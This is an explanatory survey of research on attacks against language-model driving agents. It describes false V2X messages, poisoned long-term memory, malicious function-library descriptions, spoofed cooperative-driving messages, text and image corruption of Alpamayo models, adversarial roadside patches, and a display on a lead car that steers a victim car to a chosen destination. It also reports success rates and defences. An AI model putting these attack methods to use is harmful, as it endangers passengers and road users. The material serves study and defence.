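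Suppose a scene summary contains a false report that a motorway is closed. The agent chooses a country road, calculates a later arrival, and proposes skipping a charging stop to make up the time. Each step follows from the one before, but none adds evidence that the motorway is closed. If the Personal Agent then tells the user that the car is taking another route because the motorway is closed, it explains the plan accurately but misinforms the user about the road.

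*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents navigate New York while other agents try to mislead them. In one exchange, an agent was travelling from Staten Island to Fordham University in the Bronx. Another agent told it that traffic was smoother on a different route after 7 pm and recommended the Queensboro Bridge. The first agent repeated this claim almost word for word in its written reasoning and went the wrong way, to Queens. The paper suggests that the specific time made the claim more credible. This is only one exchange, but it shows that an agent's written reasoning can look like an independent assessment when it merely repeats another agent's claim.

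Eslami and Yu describe several attack chains that work this way. In one, an attacker posing as a trusted source sends false traffic updates, which the Driving Strategy Agent treats as constraints and uses to justify a detour. Another starts with an altered road sign or a false lidar return, and the agent becomes more confident in its mistaken account of the scene as it reasons. The safety check approves both plans because they are physically safe. These chains are hypothetical, and the paper's experiments cover only the false infrastructure information and a false entry in the agent's memory.

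The paper's severity scores are also judgements. Each is the sum of four ratings from 1 to 4. The table shows the scores for some of the threats most relevant to false information and, for comparison, one threat about overloading the user.

| Threat | Human driver, low AI autonomy | Human driver, high AI autonomy | Self-driving car, low AI autonomy | Self-driving car, high AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
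| False entries in memory | 4 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| False messages between agents | 6 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Early errors that grow during reasoning | 6 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Too many questions for the user | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

In the first three rows, giving the AI agents more autonomy raises the score more than removing the human driver does. In the last row, the score for overloading the user is slightly lower in a self-driving car when AI autonomy is high, which does not support the paper's claim that automated driving makes every threat worse.

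Adding the ratings also gives all four qualities equal weight. A threat rated 1 for safety and 4 for each of the other three qualities would total 13, while one rated 4 for safety and 2 for each of the others would total 10. A carmaker that used the totals to set priorities could therefore put a persistent nuisance ahead of a danger to life.

### A single wrong number

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent by slightly altering a true value, rather than inventing a closure or a speed limit. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, changed one number about one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed or distance, by no more than 10%. They had trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on recorded traffic from German motorways. The model took a text description of the lanes, a vehicle's motion and its nearest neighbours,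 then predicted that vehicle's position over the next four seconds and whether it would change lanes.

In tests on 1,000 samples, the attack increased the average position error after four seconds from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for predicting lane changes fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so ordinary sensor noise would probably not cause this failure. The attacker has to find an input number that the model is particularly sensitive to. The most common of these included the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and ahead in the neighbouring lanes.

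To find these numbers, Wang and Liu's software tried different changes and kept those that increased the error relative to the vehicle's actual path. An attacker on the road would not know that path in advance, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a real attacker could expect. The model made predictions from recordings and did not control a car.

Models that were more accurate in normal conditions tended to lose more accuracy under attack. A smaller version of Llama 2 had almost the same position error under attack as before, but that error was already 0.88 metres. The attack therefore removed most of the larger model's advantage.

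The effect was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its F1 score fell from 95 to 88, and its position error rose by 12% rather than 29%. Wang and Liu think reasoning made the model rely on more of the available numbers. This probably helped because the rest of the description was correct, so the model could weigh the false number against accurate ones. The New York agent had no accurate information in the exchange to weigh against the misleading claim, and its reasoning only repeated that claim.

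### False information in memory

A false message is usually dangerous only while the car is acting on it, but the effect can outlast the attack if the agent stores the message's content. In their second experiment, Eslami and Yu placed a false entry in the Personal Agent's long-term memory. It advised keeping the car below about 45 km/h because of a minor internal problem. In the eight driving situations they tested, some of them urgent, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h.

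As with the roadworks notice, slowing down would have been sensible if the information had been true. Eslami and Yu also put the entry into memory themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how it would get there. They suggest a car could store such an entry by logging false V2X messages or including them in its record of the user's habits.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested that missing step with recent models, though on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks instead of driving. At the start of each task, the memory software retrieves entries that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's input. At the end, it processes a record of the task and stores the result. The researchers added malicious text to a single result that the agent received from an external tool. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks and checked whether the text affected its later behaviour.

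All five memory systems the researchers tested were vulnerable, although the effects differed considerably. Adapting the text to a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. The tests mainly used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem is not limited to the older models used in most driving experiments.

Yang and colleagues distinguish between persistence, in which the software retrieves the original false entry again, and propagation, in which the false information spreads to other entries. Suppose a car stores a false notice of a 40 km/h limit on the ring road. The next day, the agent retrieves the notice, drives at 40, and stores a record that it usually takes the ring road at that speed. The new entry doesn't mention the notice, so deleting the notice would leave the slow habit in place. A technician would also struggle to trace the habit to a radio message from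 weeks earlier.

The results may not apply directly to false traffic reports, because the malicious text in MemoryDojo consisted of instructions to the agent. A false fact contains no suspicious command, so it could be harder to filter out. But information about roadworks goes out of date, and a well-designed memory could delete it after a few days.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents that store and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory. This creates a conflict for carmakers, since a Personal Agent is useful largely because it remembers the user's preferences and habits.

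### Corrupted functions

Some driving agents request information by calling functions instead of receiving a finished scene summary. These functions are small pieces of software that, for example, list nearby objects or predict another vehicle's path. The agent reads a short description of each function in a shared library, chooses one, and receives the result. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) studies an attacker who adds a malicious function to this library or rewrites an existing description. The attacker must be able to alter the library, perhaps through a compromised software supplier, but does not need to change the language model or its instructions.

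Long and Li tested two driving systems, AgentDriver and AgentThink. AgentDriver uses four agents based on GPT-3.5 for perception, memory, reasoning and planning. Only the perception agent calls functions. The planning agent receives that agent's results both directly and through the memory and reasoning agents, so a false result can appear to have more support than it does. AgentThink alternates between agents that reason and agents that call functions, so a false result can influence which function the system calls next.

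The wording of a function's description strongly affected whether the agent chose it. AgentDriver called a function with an ordinary description 18.3% of the time. Adding a misleading claim to the description raised that to 34.5%. When the description resembled a completed function call, the agent chose the function 98% of the time. It seems to have followed a familiar format instead of comparing what the functions were for.

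Long and Li ran both systems on nuScenes recordings and compared the planned paths with those of the human drivers. They counted an attack as successful if the path deviated by more than 3 metres or hit an object.

| Result | AgentDriver, no attack | AgentDriver, attacked | AgentThink, no attack | AgentThink, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 1.46 m | 10.52 m | 1.57 m | 9.86 m |
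| Paths that hit an object | 0.25% | 4.58% | 0.31% | 3.57% |
| Cases meeting the success criterion | 15.5% | 86.3% | 16.3% | 84.2% |

Most of the attacks counted in the 86.3% success rate produced a different path without a collision, and about one case in six met the success criterion even without an attack. A large deviation from the human driver's path is not always dangerous. For example, a car travelling at 35 km/h where the human drove at 50 would be about 12 metres behind after three seconds. Because the recordings could not respond to the planned path, the tests do not show whether the system would have corrected its mistake as the car moved.

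The attack lasted longer when the false result passed through more agents. Few cases showed very large deviations when the result went directly to the planner, but about 30% to 40% deviated by more than 20 metres when it passed through the memory or reasoning agents first. Long and Li suggest that the later agents reinterpreted the false information in ways that reinforced it.

Eight defences made little difference. The most effective, which added instructions restricting the model's behaviour, reduced the attack's success rate from 86.3% to 78.7%, and rewording the prompts had no effect. Most of these defences look for malicious text from outside the system, but here the text was inside a library the agents trusted. Long and Li call for checks on the origin and purpose of function calls. A carmaker could also fix the list of functions before the car leaves the factory and allow changes only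 through verified updates. It remains to be tested whether newer models would be less easily misled by a description's format.

### Cars that cooperate in natural language

The experiments so far concern false information inside one car. If cars describe the road to each other in sentences, an attacker can send false descriptions directly to another car's agent. Gao and colleagues simulated cars cooperating this way to study the risk and a defence called SafeCoop. Each car's agent describes the scene, the objects in it, where the car is going and what it intends to do next. It sends this text with the car's position, speed and heading. The receiving agent combines the messages with its own camera images and chooses an action.

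Sentences can express what a list of detected objects usually leaves out, such as that a pedestrian seems about to cross but may hesitate. They are also ambiguous, because one car's left may be another car's right. Gao and colleagues use a language model to turn each description into an object, a distance, an angle and a level of confidence. They then use ordinary geometry to convert these values to the receiver's point of view, and a language model writes a new sentence. In one example, a red vehicle "nearby" becomes a vehicle 4 metres away with a confidence of 0.3.

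The conversion depends on the position and heading that the sender reports. If a car falsifies its heading by 10 degrees, a pedestrian it describes as 50 metres away will appear almost 9 metres from their true position. The description itself could be correct, so checking its wording alone would not reveal the error.

Gao and colleagues tested four types of attack:

- In connection disruption, the attacker blocks some or all of the messages.
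- In relay or replay interference, the attacker delays a message or sends an old one alongside the current one.
- In content spoofing, the attacker invents emergencies, moves or removes objects, or falsifies the sender's intentions and motion.
- In multi-connection forgery, which is a Sybil attack, the attacker adds false vehicles to support another attack.

Some of the spoofed messages also contained dangerous driving instructions, so the study's results for false content do not separate the effect of false facts from that of prompt injection.

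### False content and incomplete routes

The closed-loop tests took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using 32 difficult traffic scenarios. In each scenario, GPT-4.1 mini controlled four cars that cooperated over distances of up to 200 metres.

The driving score is the percentage of the route a car completes, reduced by a penalty for each collision or other violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, and hitting a fixed object by 0.65. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 48. The collision figures below are the sum of the paper's separate rates for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects.

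| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation | 55.94 | 72.07% | 1.03 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.71% | 2.44 |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 2.85 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 58.08% | 1.70 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 1.41 |
| False content and forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 1.36 |
| False content, with defence | 51.27 | 62.53% | 1.28 |

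Cars that received false content had the lowest driving score, below that of cars that did not cooperate at all, because they completed much less of their routes. They hit pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects less often per kilometre than cars without cooperation. If they had completed 72% of their routes, as cars with honest cooperation did, and received the same average penalties, their score would have been about 51.

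In these tests, false content therefore mostly kept cars from reaching their destinations. The paper doesn't explain whether they stopped, took wrong turns or ran out of time. The attack also raised the collision rate by more than a third compared with honest cooperation.

Lost messages led to the highest collision rate, even though the driving score was better than without cooperation. The collision rate may have been higher because the agents relied on incomplete messages, while cars that never cooperated relied on their own cameras throughout.

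Forged identities did not strengthen the attack. The score was 30.31 with false content alone, 35.13 with three forged vehicles added, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty. Gao and colleagues suspected that longer messages gave the language model more computation before answering. To test this, they replaced the messages with meaningless characters, and 4,096 of these raised the score of a car without cooperation from 34.72 to 40.02.

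If this explanation is correct, about a quarter of the apparent benefit of honest cooperation could come from extra computation. Comparing false content with the score of 40.02 would also be fairer, and would make the attack look more harmful. However, the tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even with honest cooperation, the cars had about one collision per kilometre, far too many for a production system to be allowed on the road.

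### Three defence agents

SafeCoop uses three language-model agents to check each message before the driving agent uses it. The firewall agent looks for harmful information and signs of malicious intent. The language-perception agent compares the message's description of the scene with the receiving car's front camera image, but only for areas that both cars can see. The consensus agent compares the message with other cars' messages, the receiver's own account of the scene and the sender's earlier messages.

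Each agent scores the sender from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating greater suspicion. SafeCoop averages the three scores and ignores the sender's messages if the result is above 2.5, so one agent cannot reject a message alone. If the camera comparison gives a 5 and the other two agents give a 1, the average is about 2.3, and the message gets through. Gao and colleagues chose a stricter rule within the firewall and camera checks, where the most suspicious part of a message determines the score.

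Against false content, the defence raised the driving score from 30.31 to 51.27, recovering about four fifths of the loss. It helped less against delayed and replayed messages, raising the score only from 42.30 to 46.26. In that test, route completion fell slightly and collisions with vehicles became slightly more common.

The detection results explain much of the difference. The F1 score for identifying the attackers was 62.25% with false content and 67.32% when the attacker also forged identities, but only 33.43% with delayed or replayed messages. The firewall alone scored 14.72% against these messages, because an old description of an ordinary road contains nothing harmful. Adding the camera comparison raised the score to 28.61%, and adding the consensus agent raised it to 33.43%.

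Ordinary time-stamp checks, which Gao and colleagues recommend adding, could prevent much of this weakness because they are faster and more reliable than asking a language model whether a description seems old. The content checks would still be needed against insiders, who can put old descriptions into newly signed messages.

### Delays and newer models

Gao and colleagues also compared six language models as the defence agents, testing them against false content with forged identities. The delay is the total time the defence took, with the three agents working in parallel.

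| Model | Detection F1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6.85% | 1.01 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.48% | 0.73 s |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.35% | 2.81 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32% | 0.98 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51% | 3.10 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65% | 0.74 s |

None of the models met the real-time requirement, which the paper gives as 20 to 500 milliseconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 20 metres in 0.73 seconds and 86 metres in 3.1 seconds. These delays did not affect the driving scores because the simulator paused until every model had answered. The score of 51.27 therefore reflects a defence that works instantly, and the same defence would do worse on a real road whenever the car had to react quickly.

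All six models are old as of December 2026, and apparently no one has published a replication with stronger ones. The two smallest models in the table performed far worse than the others, which suggests that newer models would detect more false content. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate and one of the fastest, so better detection does not always take longer. A stronger model may help less against replayed messages, because the descriptions in them were once accurate. Recent work on cooperative driving has paid more attention to forms of data other than text. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* lists false neural-network features, object lists and positions in its discussion of malicious vehicles, but not false sentences.

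A filter for text alone can be much faster. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) reports a delay of 118 milliseconds for 95% of messages, within its limit of 150. The system looks for manipulative text and restricts what the language model can output, but it does not compare messages with camera images, so a politely worded false report of roadworks could pass.

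The paper's attack results conflict, which makes them hard to interpret. In one passage, models without protection accepted 0.6% of 500 attacks, but a later comparison on the same test implies that one of those models accepted more than 34%. The delay figure applies only to advisory services. Dewangan and Msahli exclude collision avoidance from their design and note that language models in V2X systems are not yet part of safety-critical control. Current projects use them to summarise messages, assist operators and support decisions at roadside units.

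## Driving models that reason from camera images

A vision-language-action model plans a path from camera images without first producing a scene summary, so a poster or display in view of the camera can directly change its decision. Experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results on how closely the model's written explanation is linked to its path, so it is unclear whether checking the explanation would reveal a problem.

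### How Alpamayo turns images into a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. A vision encoder divides each camera image into small squares and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. Each image token is a list of numbers representing part of the picture. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, arranged in 16 columns and 10 rows. Seven cameras would produce more than 1,100 tokens for a single moment, so NVIDIA also developed encoders that compress the images further.

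The image tokens then enter a language model, along with the car's recent motion and a short text prompt. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the prompt is an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning and then produce a path. The model writes this reasoning one token at a time.

A separate decoder produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. Equations of motion convert these values into positions. Small errors can grow along the path. At 20 metres per second, a constant curvature error equivalent to a bend with a radius of one kilometre moves the last point about 8 metres sideways. The car normally follows only the first part of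 a path before the model calculates a new one, which gives the model a chance to correct such an error.

The path decoder takes as input the language model's internal features for the images, the recent motion and the explanation. The explanation can therefore influence the path, but image information can also reach the decoder without appearing in the explanation.

NVIDIA measured how often the model's explanation agreed with its path. Software classified the movements in each path, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour in the explanation. A match scored 1, and a mismatch or an unclear explanation scored 0. After training on examples, a small version of the model averaged 0.62. Further training that rewarded only good explanations raised their quality grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the agreement score to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement,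 the score rose to 0.85, so the model still failed the test about one time in seven with no one interfering.

The explanation is also a poor summary of the scene, because NVIDIA trained the model to mention only the factors behind its decision. An explanation that leaves out a cyclist doesn't show whether the model detected one. The rest of the model's information about the scene is in its internal features, which have no labelled entry for "cyclist" that an engineer could compare with the lidar data.

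NVIDIA includes explanations to improve driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases with written reasoning and 17% without it. Models can also perform well without reasoning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo R1's size.

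### Fog, darkness and noise

In *Lost in Fog* (May 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested how Alpamayo R1 responds to poor images. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, using the original images and eight digitally altered versions. The alterations imitated natural disturbances, and the researchers did not search for the most harmful alterations. They counted the model's explanation as changed if even one word differed.

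| Disturbance | Explanations changed | Paths with a deviation above 5 m | Rise in average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m |
| Noise, weakest | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m |
| Brighter image | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m |
| Dense fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m |
| Noise, second level | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m |
| Darker image | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m |
| Noise, third level | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m |
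| Noise, strongest | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m |

The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it changed, the path deviated from the model's original path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

Most of the changes affected the meaning, with at least one action or object different in 98.9% of the changed explanations. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in the lane because nothing needed attention. The wording was no less certain with poor images than with clear ones.

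The average path error rose most at stop signals and when the car was following another vehicle. With clear images, the model had been most accurate in vehicle following, perhaps because the vehicle ahead is a useful visual cue.

### What the distances mean

The deviation of 21.8 metres combines the distances between the two paths at all 64 points, so it is much larger than their typical separation. It is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Two paths exactly 1 metre apart at every point would have a deviation of √64, or 8 metres. Dividing by 8 therefore gives a typical separation of about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not.

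The other results support this reading. The average path error, or mean distance from the human driver's route, was about 2.0 metres with the original images and 2.1 metres with the altered ones. Two paths with these errors can be at most about 4.1 metres apart on average, yet the mean deviation across all comparisons was about 10 metres.

The separation probably grows along the path. If it rose steadily from zero, a deviation of 21.8 metres would put the last point, 6.4 seconds ahead, about 4.7 metres from its original position. A sideways shift of that size would be more than a lane's width, but the error would be less serious if it only put the car further along the same lane.

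A path can also move without becoming less accurate. Suppose the original path puts the car 2 metres ahead of where the human driver was, and the altered images put it 2 metres behind. The two paths are 4 metres apart, but the average path error is still 2 metres. When the error is averaged across many scenarios, paths that improve also cancel out some of those that get worse.

This helps explain why darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but raised the average error by only 0.05 metres, a difference that could be due to chance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the car's recent motion kept the path close to the original. However, more than half of the paths deviated from the original by over 5 metres, even though they were hardly less accurate on average.

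Some of the movement may come from the model's randomness. Alpamayo chooses words partly at random and starts each path from random numbers. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random-number generator before every run, so identical images produce identical results. But if a disturbance changes the length of the explanation, the path may start from different random numbers. Part of the 21.8 metres could then be the difference between two equally good paths. Rerunning the original images with a different random seed would show how large this effect is.

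Poor images may still be harmful despite the small rise in average error, because a model can score well on recorded drives with little help from the camera. A car's recent motion predicts much of what it will do in the next few seconds. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested a different model, Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front camera image and three seconds of motion history. When they removed the image entirely, the average path error on recorded drives rose by only 7.1%.

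In closed-loop tests, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. Severely reducing the image's resolution did more harm, lowering the score by 31.5%. But even with clear images the model collided in 76.6% of runs, and one way of scrambling the image features improved its score. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the limits of tests on recordings than of the effect of any particular disturbance.

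Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard image filters as defences, including blurring and compression. The best reduced the average deviation by 0.7 metres, from about 22 metres, and none made a statistically significant difference. Filtering reduced the largest deviations by 9.8 metres but increased the small ones by 7.9 metres. The researchers conclude that a car should filter images only when the disturbance is severe. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because unusually large results tend to shrink in a second run and unusually small ones tend to grow.

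### Corrupted text

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text that Alpamayo receives and left the images unchanged. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and altered individual characters, while trying to preserve the meaning. They tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning.

On 195 recorded samples, the researchers tried up to 100 random corruptions of the text and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. A language model divided each explanation into the important object, its relation to the car, the risk and the planned action, then judged how much the meaning had changed. An attack on the path succeeded if it added more than 1 metre to the average path error.

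| Result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation changed, recordings | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Path worsened, recordings | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Path worsened, closed-loop simulation | 72% | 48% |

Allowing many attempts makes success much more likely. If each corruption had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. A model that chooses its words partly at random may also write a different explanation by chance, and a search that keeps any success will count those changes too.

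The closed-loop tests used 50 simulated drives and, without any search, gave the model one random corruption each time it planned a path. The higher success rates suggest that small errors built up as the car moved, although the two tests used different scenes and definitions of success. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 caused about three or four additional collisions.

Changes in the explanation were only weakly related to changes in the path. In the tests on recordings, the share of Alpamayo 1's paths that led to a collision fell slightly under attacks that changed its explanation, but rose by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%, under attacks that worsened the path.

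It is less clear how an attacker would corrupt the text in a real car. Teymoorianfard and colleagues point to errors in speech recognition and other language interfaces, but they mostly altered the model's standard prompt, which a carmaker could store in the software where input from a microphone or radio couldn't change it. Alpamayo 1.5's navigation instructions are a more plausible target because they change from trip to trip. Corrupting them changed the explanation in 36.3% of cases and worsened the path in 12.4%.

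As a defence, the researchers restored ordinary formatting and corrected misspelled words using a small vocabulary. This cut the attack's success rate against Alpamayo 1's explanations from 83.6% to 42.8% and added almost no delay. It would not stop correctly spelled false information or an altered image. The models mostly ignored malicious commands in clean text, so corrupting the text had more effect than the commands' meaning.

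### Why the two studies disagree

| | Priyadershi and Frtunikj | Teymoorianfard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Camera images | Text |
| Attempts on each recording | One for each of eight disturbances | Up to 100 random corruptions |
| Explanation changed if | Any word differed | The meaning differed enough |
| Path compared with | The model's original path | The human driver's path |
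| Link between explanation and path | Strong | Weak |

The most important difference between the studies is probably which input they altered. The language model and the path decoder both use the image features, so fog can affect the explanation and the path together even if neither influences the other. Corrupted text can disrupt the explanation while the path decoder still has accurate image features. The studies are therefore compatible if changes in the images affect the explanation and the path separately.

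Teymoorianfard and colleagues searched separately for corruptions that changed the explanation and corruptions that worsened the path. The successful corruptions may have differed between the two searches. Because searches can also find unusual cases, the text they found may have affected one output much more than the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied the same eight disturbances to every scenario without selecting them for their effects.

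How the explanations were judged probably matters less. Comparing exact wording can count a harmless rephrasing as a change, but very few of the changes in *Lost in Fog* were harmless rephrasings. The path measures differ more. Darker images moved many paths without making them much less accurate, and most of those cases would not have counted as successful attacks in *ReasonBreak*. If Priyadershi and Frtunikj had measured only the extra error, they might have found a weaker link too.

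The models' training may also have contributed. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say Alpamayo 1 was trained without reinforcement learning, the stage in which NVIDIA rewarded agreement between explanations and paths. But they also found a weak link between the two in Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so its absence in Alpamayo 1 cannot be the whole explanation.

### Explanations as an alarm

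Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using changes in the explanation as a warning that the path may be unreliable. In their tests, the alarm caught 64.7% of deviations above 5 metres and went off in 10.2% of other cases. It worked best with mild disturbances. With the weakest noise, it caught 78.7% of large deviations, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. With the strongest noise, it caught 63.3%, and the false-alarm rate was 27.1%.

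In the tests, 83% of the alarms were correct, but about 44% of all cases had large deviations. If only 1% of paths in ordinary driving deviated that much, about 6% of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A deviation of 5 metres also corresponds to a typical separation of only about 0.6 metres at each point, which is not always dangerous.

The tests compared explanations of clear and disturbed versions of the same image, but a car driving through fog has no clear version to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive moments or training software to recognise suspicious ones, but they have not yet tested either method. Explanations should change when a traffic light turns green or a pedestrian steps into the road, so the software would have to distinguish these changes from those caused by faults.

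Comparing the model's explanation with its path would not require a clear image. The rule that NVIDIA used in training could flag a left turn paired with an explanation for staying in lane. The rule would miss an attack that makes the model wrongly describe the road as clear and accelerate, because the explanation and the path would agree.

An alarm may have less information to check in the newest models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge doesn't always write out its reasoning, so it may give no explanation when a scene looks simple, and a disturbed image could make a scene look simple. The larger Alpamayo 2 Super produces a path, its reasoning, a driving intention and answers to questions, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. These outputs could help developers find faults, but they aren't independent evidence about the road if they all depend on the same images.

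A change in the explanation is therefore most useful as one of several reasons to drive more cautiously. An unchanged explanation is weak evidence that the path is safe, because the alarm missed about a third of the large deviations even when no attacker was trying to evade it.

### Posters beside the road

Attackers can make a model's explanation wrong in a way they choose. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three camera-based driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, by placing adversarial patches on simulated advertising panels. The patches were patterns designed to mislead a model and contained no readable instructions. The researchers developed them by observing the models' answers, without access to the models' internal workings.

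In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model report a clear road and recommend accelerating. In the other, a billboard beside a motorway was meant to make the model recommend a right turn towards a concrete barrier.

| Model | Dangerous advice, crossing | Dangerous advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
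|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

With a patch, the models gave the dangerous advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames across both scenarios, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The rates differ too little between models to show which design is safest, and they measure recommendations, not collisions.

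LeapVAD, which has a component specifically for detecting important objects, mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames at the crossing, more often than the other models did, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4% of them. It must therefore have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. Some of these mentions may not be real detections, because the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", which would also appear in a statement that there were no pedestrians.

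The false descriptions were fluent and seemed logical. For example, the model Dolphins described a clear road and left out the pedestrian. An alarm that checked for confused writing or a mismatch between the explanation and the recommended action would have missed this.

Fernandez and colleagues argue that requiring agreement across three to five frames would fail as a defence, though they did not test any defences. The dangerous advice lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, half a second apart, or roughly three to four seconds. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 25 metres in three seconds, and the patches were most effective when the car was 10 to 25 metres away. Waiting for the advice to change could therefore leave the car too little room to stop.

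The tests took place only in simulation, and success against research models may not carry over to commercial cars, as the tests of traffic-sign stickers showed. Fernandez and colleagues propose a test with physical displays on a closed course as the next step.

### A display on the car ahead

A poster can affect a car only while the car's cameras can see it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied an attacker who drives in front of the victim's car with a display on the back of the attacking vehicle. Their system, JackZebra, tries to lead the victim's car to a destination of the attacker's choice without causing a crash. This could put a robotaxi passenger in danger even if the car drives safely all the way.

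JackZebra prepares a set of images, each designed to steer the victim in a particular direction. A rear-facing camera monitors the victim's response. If the victim begins to turn back towards its planned route, JackZebra switches to an image that steers it away from it again. This feedback lets the attacker correct small errors before they build up over a long drive.

The researchers tested two driving models in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, while TCP is a smaller conventional network without a language model. JackZebra diverted each of them on 34 of 39 routes, so the language model neither caused the weakness nor protected against it. An attack counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination. Attacks succeeded less often on routes with more junctions. JackZebra diverted SimLingo on 12 of the 13 routes with one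 junction and 10 of the 13 with three.

Sun and colleagues compared the diverted cars' driving with ordinary drives along the same routes to judge whether it looked normal. The diverted cars followed slightly smoother paths and changed steering direction about as often. They also braked hard less often, averaging 44 times compared with 97, probably because the attacker's vehicle kept a steady distance ahead. Both counts are high for ordinary driving, so although the attack made the ride no rougher, the comparison doesn't show that a passenger would find it comfortable.

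The diverted cars ran no red lights but broke the rules at two of five stop signs, where the ordinary drives had no violations. In both cases, the diverted car stopped behind the attacker's vehicle but did not stop again at the stop line. The evaluation covered only the car's movements, so it does not show whether a written explanation from SimLingo would have revealed the attack.

Weather and lighting had a limited effect. On one route, the victim followed the attacker all the way in 11 of the 14 combinations tested. Heavy rain blurred the display in two of the failures, and reflected sunlight changed its colours in the third.

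The attacker normally needs the victim's driving model or a similar one to prepare the images. Images designed for one version of TCP also worked well on two others. On four routes, one of these versions followed the attacker to the end every time, while the other completed between 79% and 100% of each route. The three versions are closely related, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on an unfamiliar commercial system.

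The physical test was much simpler than the simulations. A small model car controlled by TCP drove indoors behind another model car with a phone screen on its back. Images on the screen made the TCP car steer left and right as intended, but the researchers followed a fixed sequence and did not lead the car through junctions to a destination. They did not test SimLingo physically.

As a defence, Sun and colleagues smoothed parts of the image with unusually sharp changes in brightness or colour, which are common in adversarial patches. This added about 11 milliseconds per frame and reduced the number of successful attacks on TCP from 13 to 9 out of 14. These counts overstate the improvement, because on the four routes where the attack succeeded only without the defence, the defended victim still followed the attacker for 98% to 99% of the way before drifting off near the end. A more thorough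 image-cleaning method would take about 200 milliseconds per frame, too slow for the 20 frames a second these models process.

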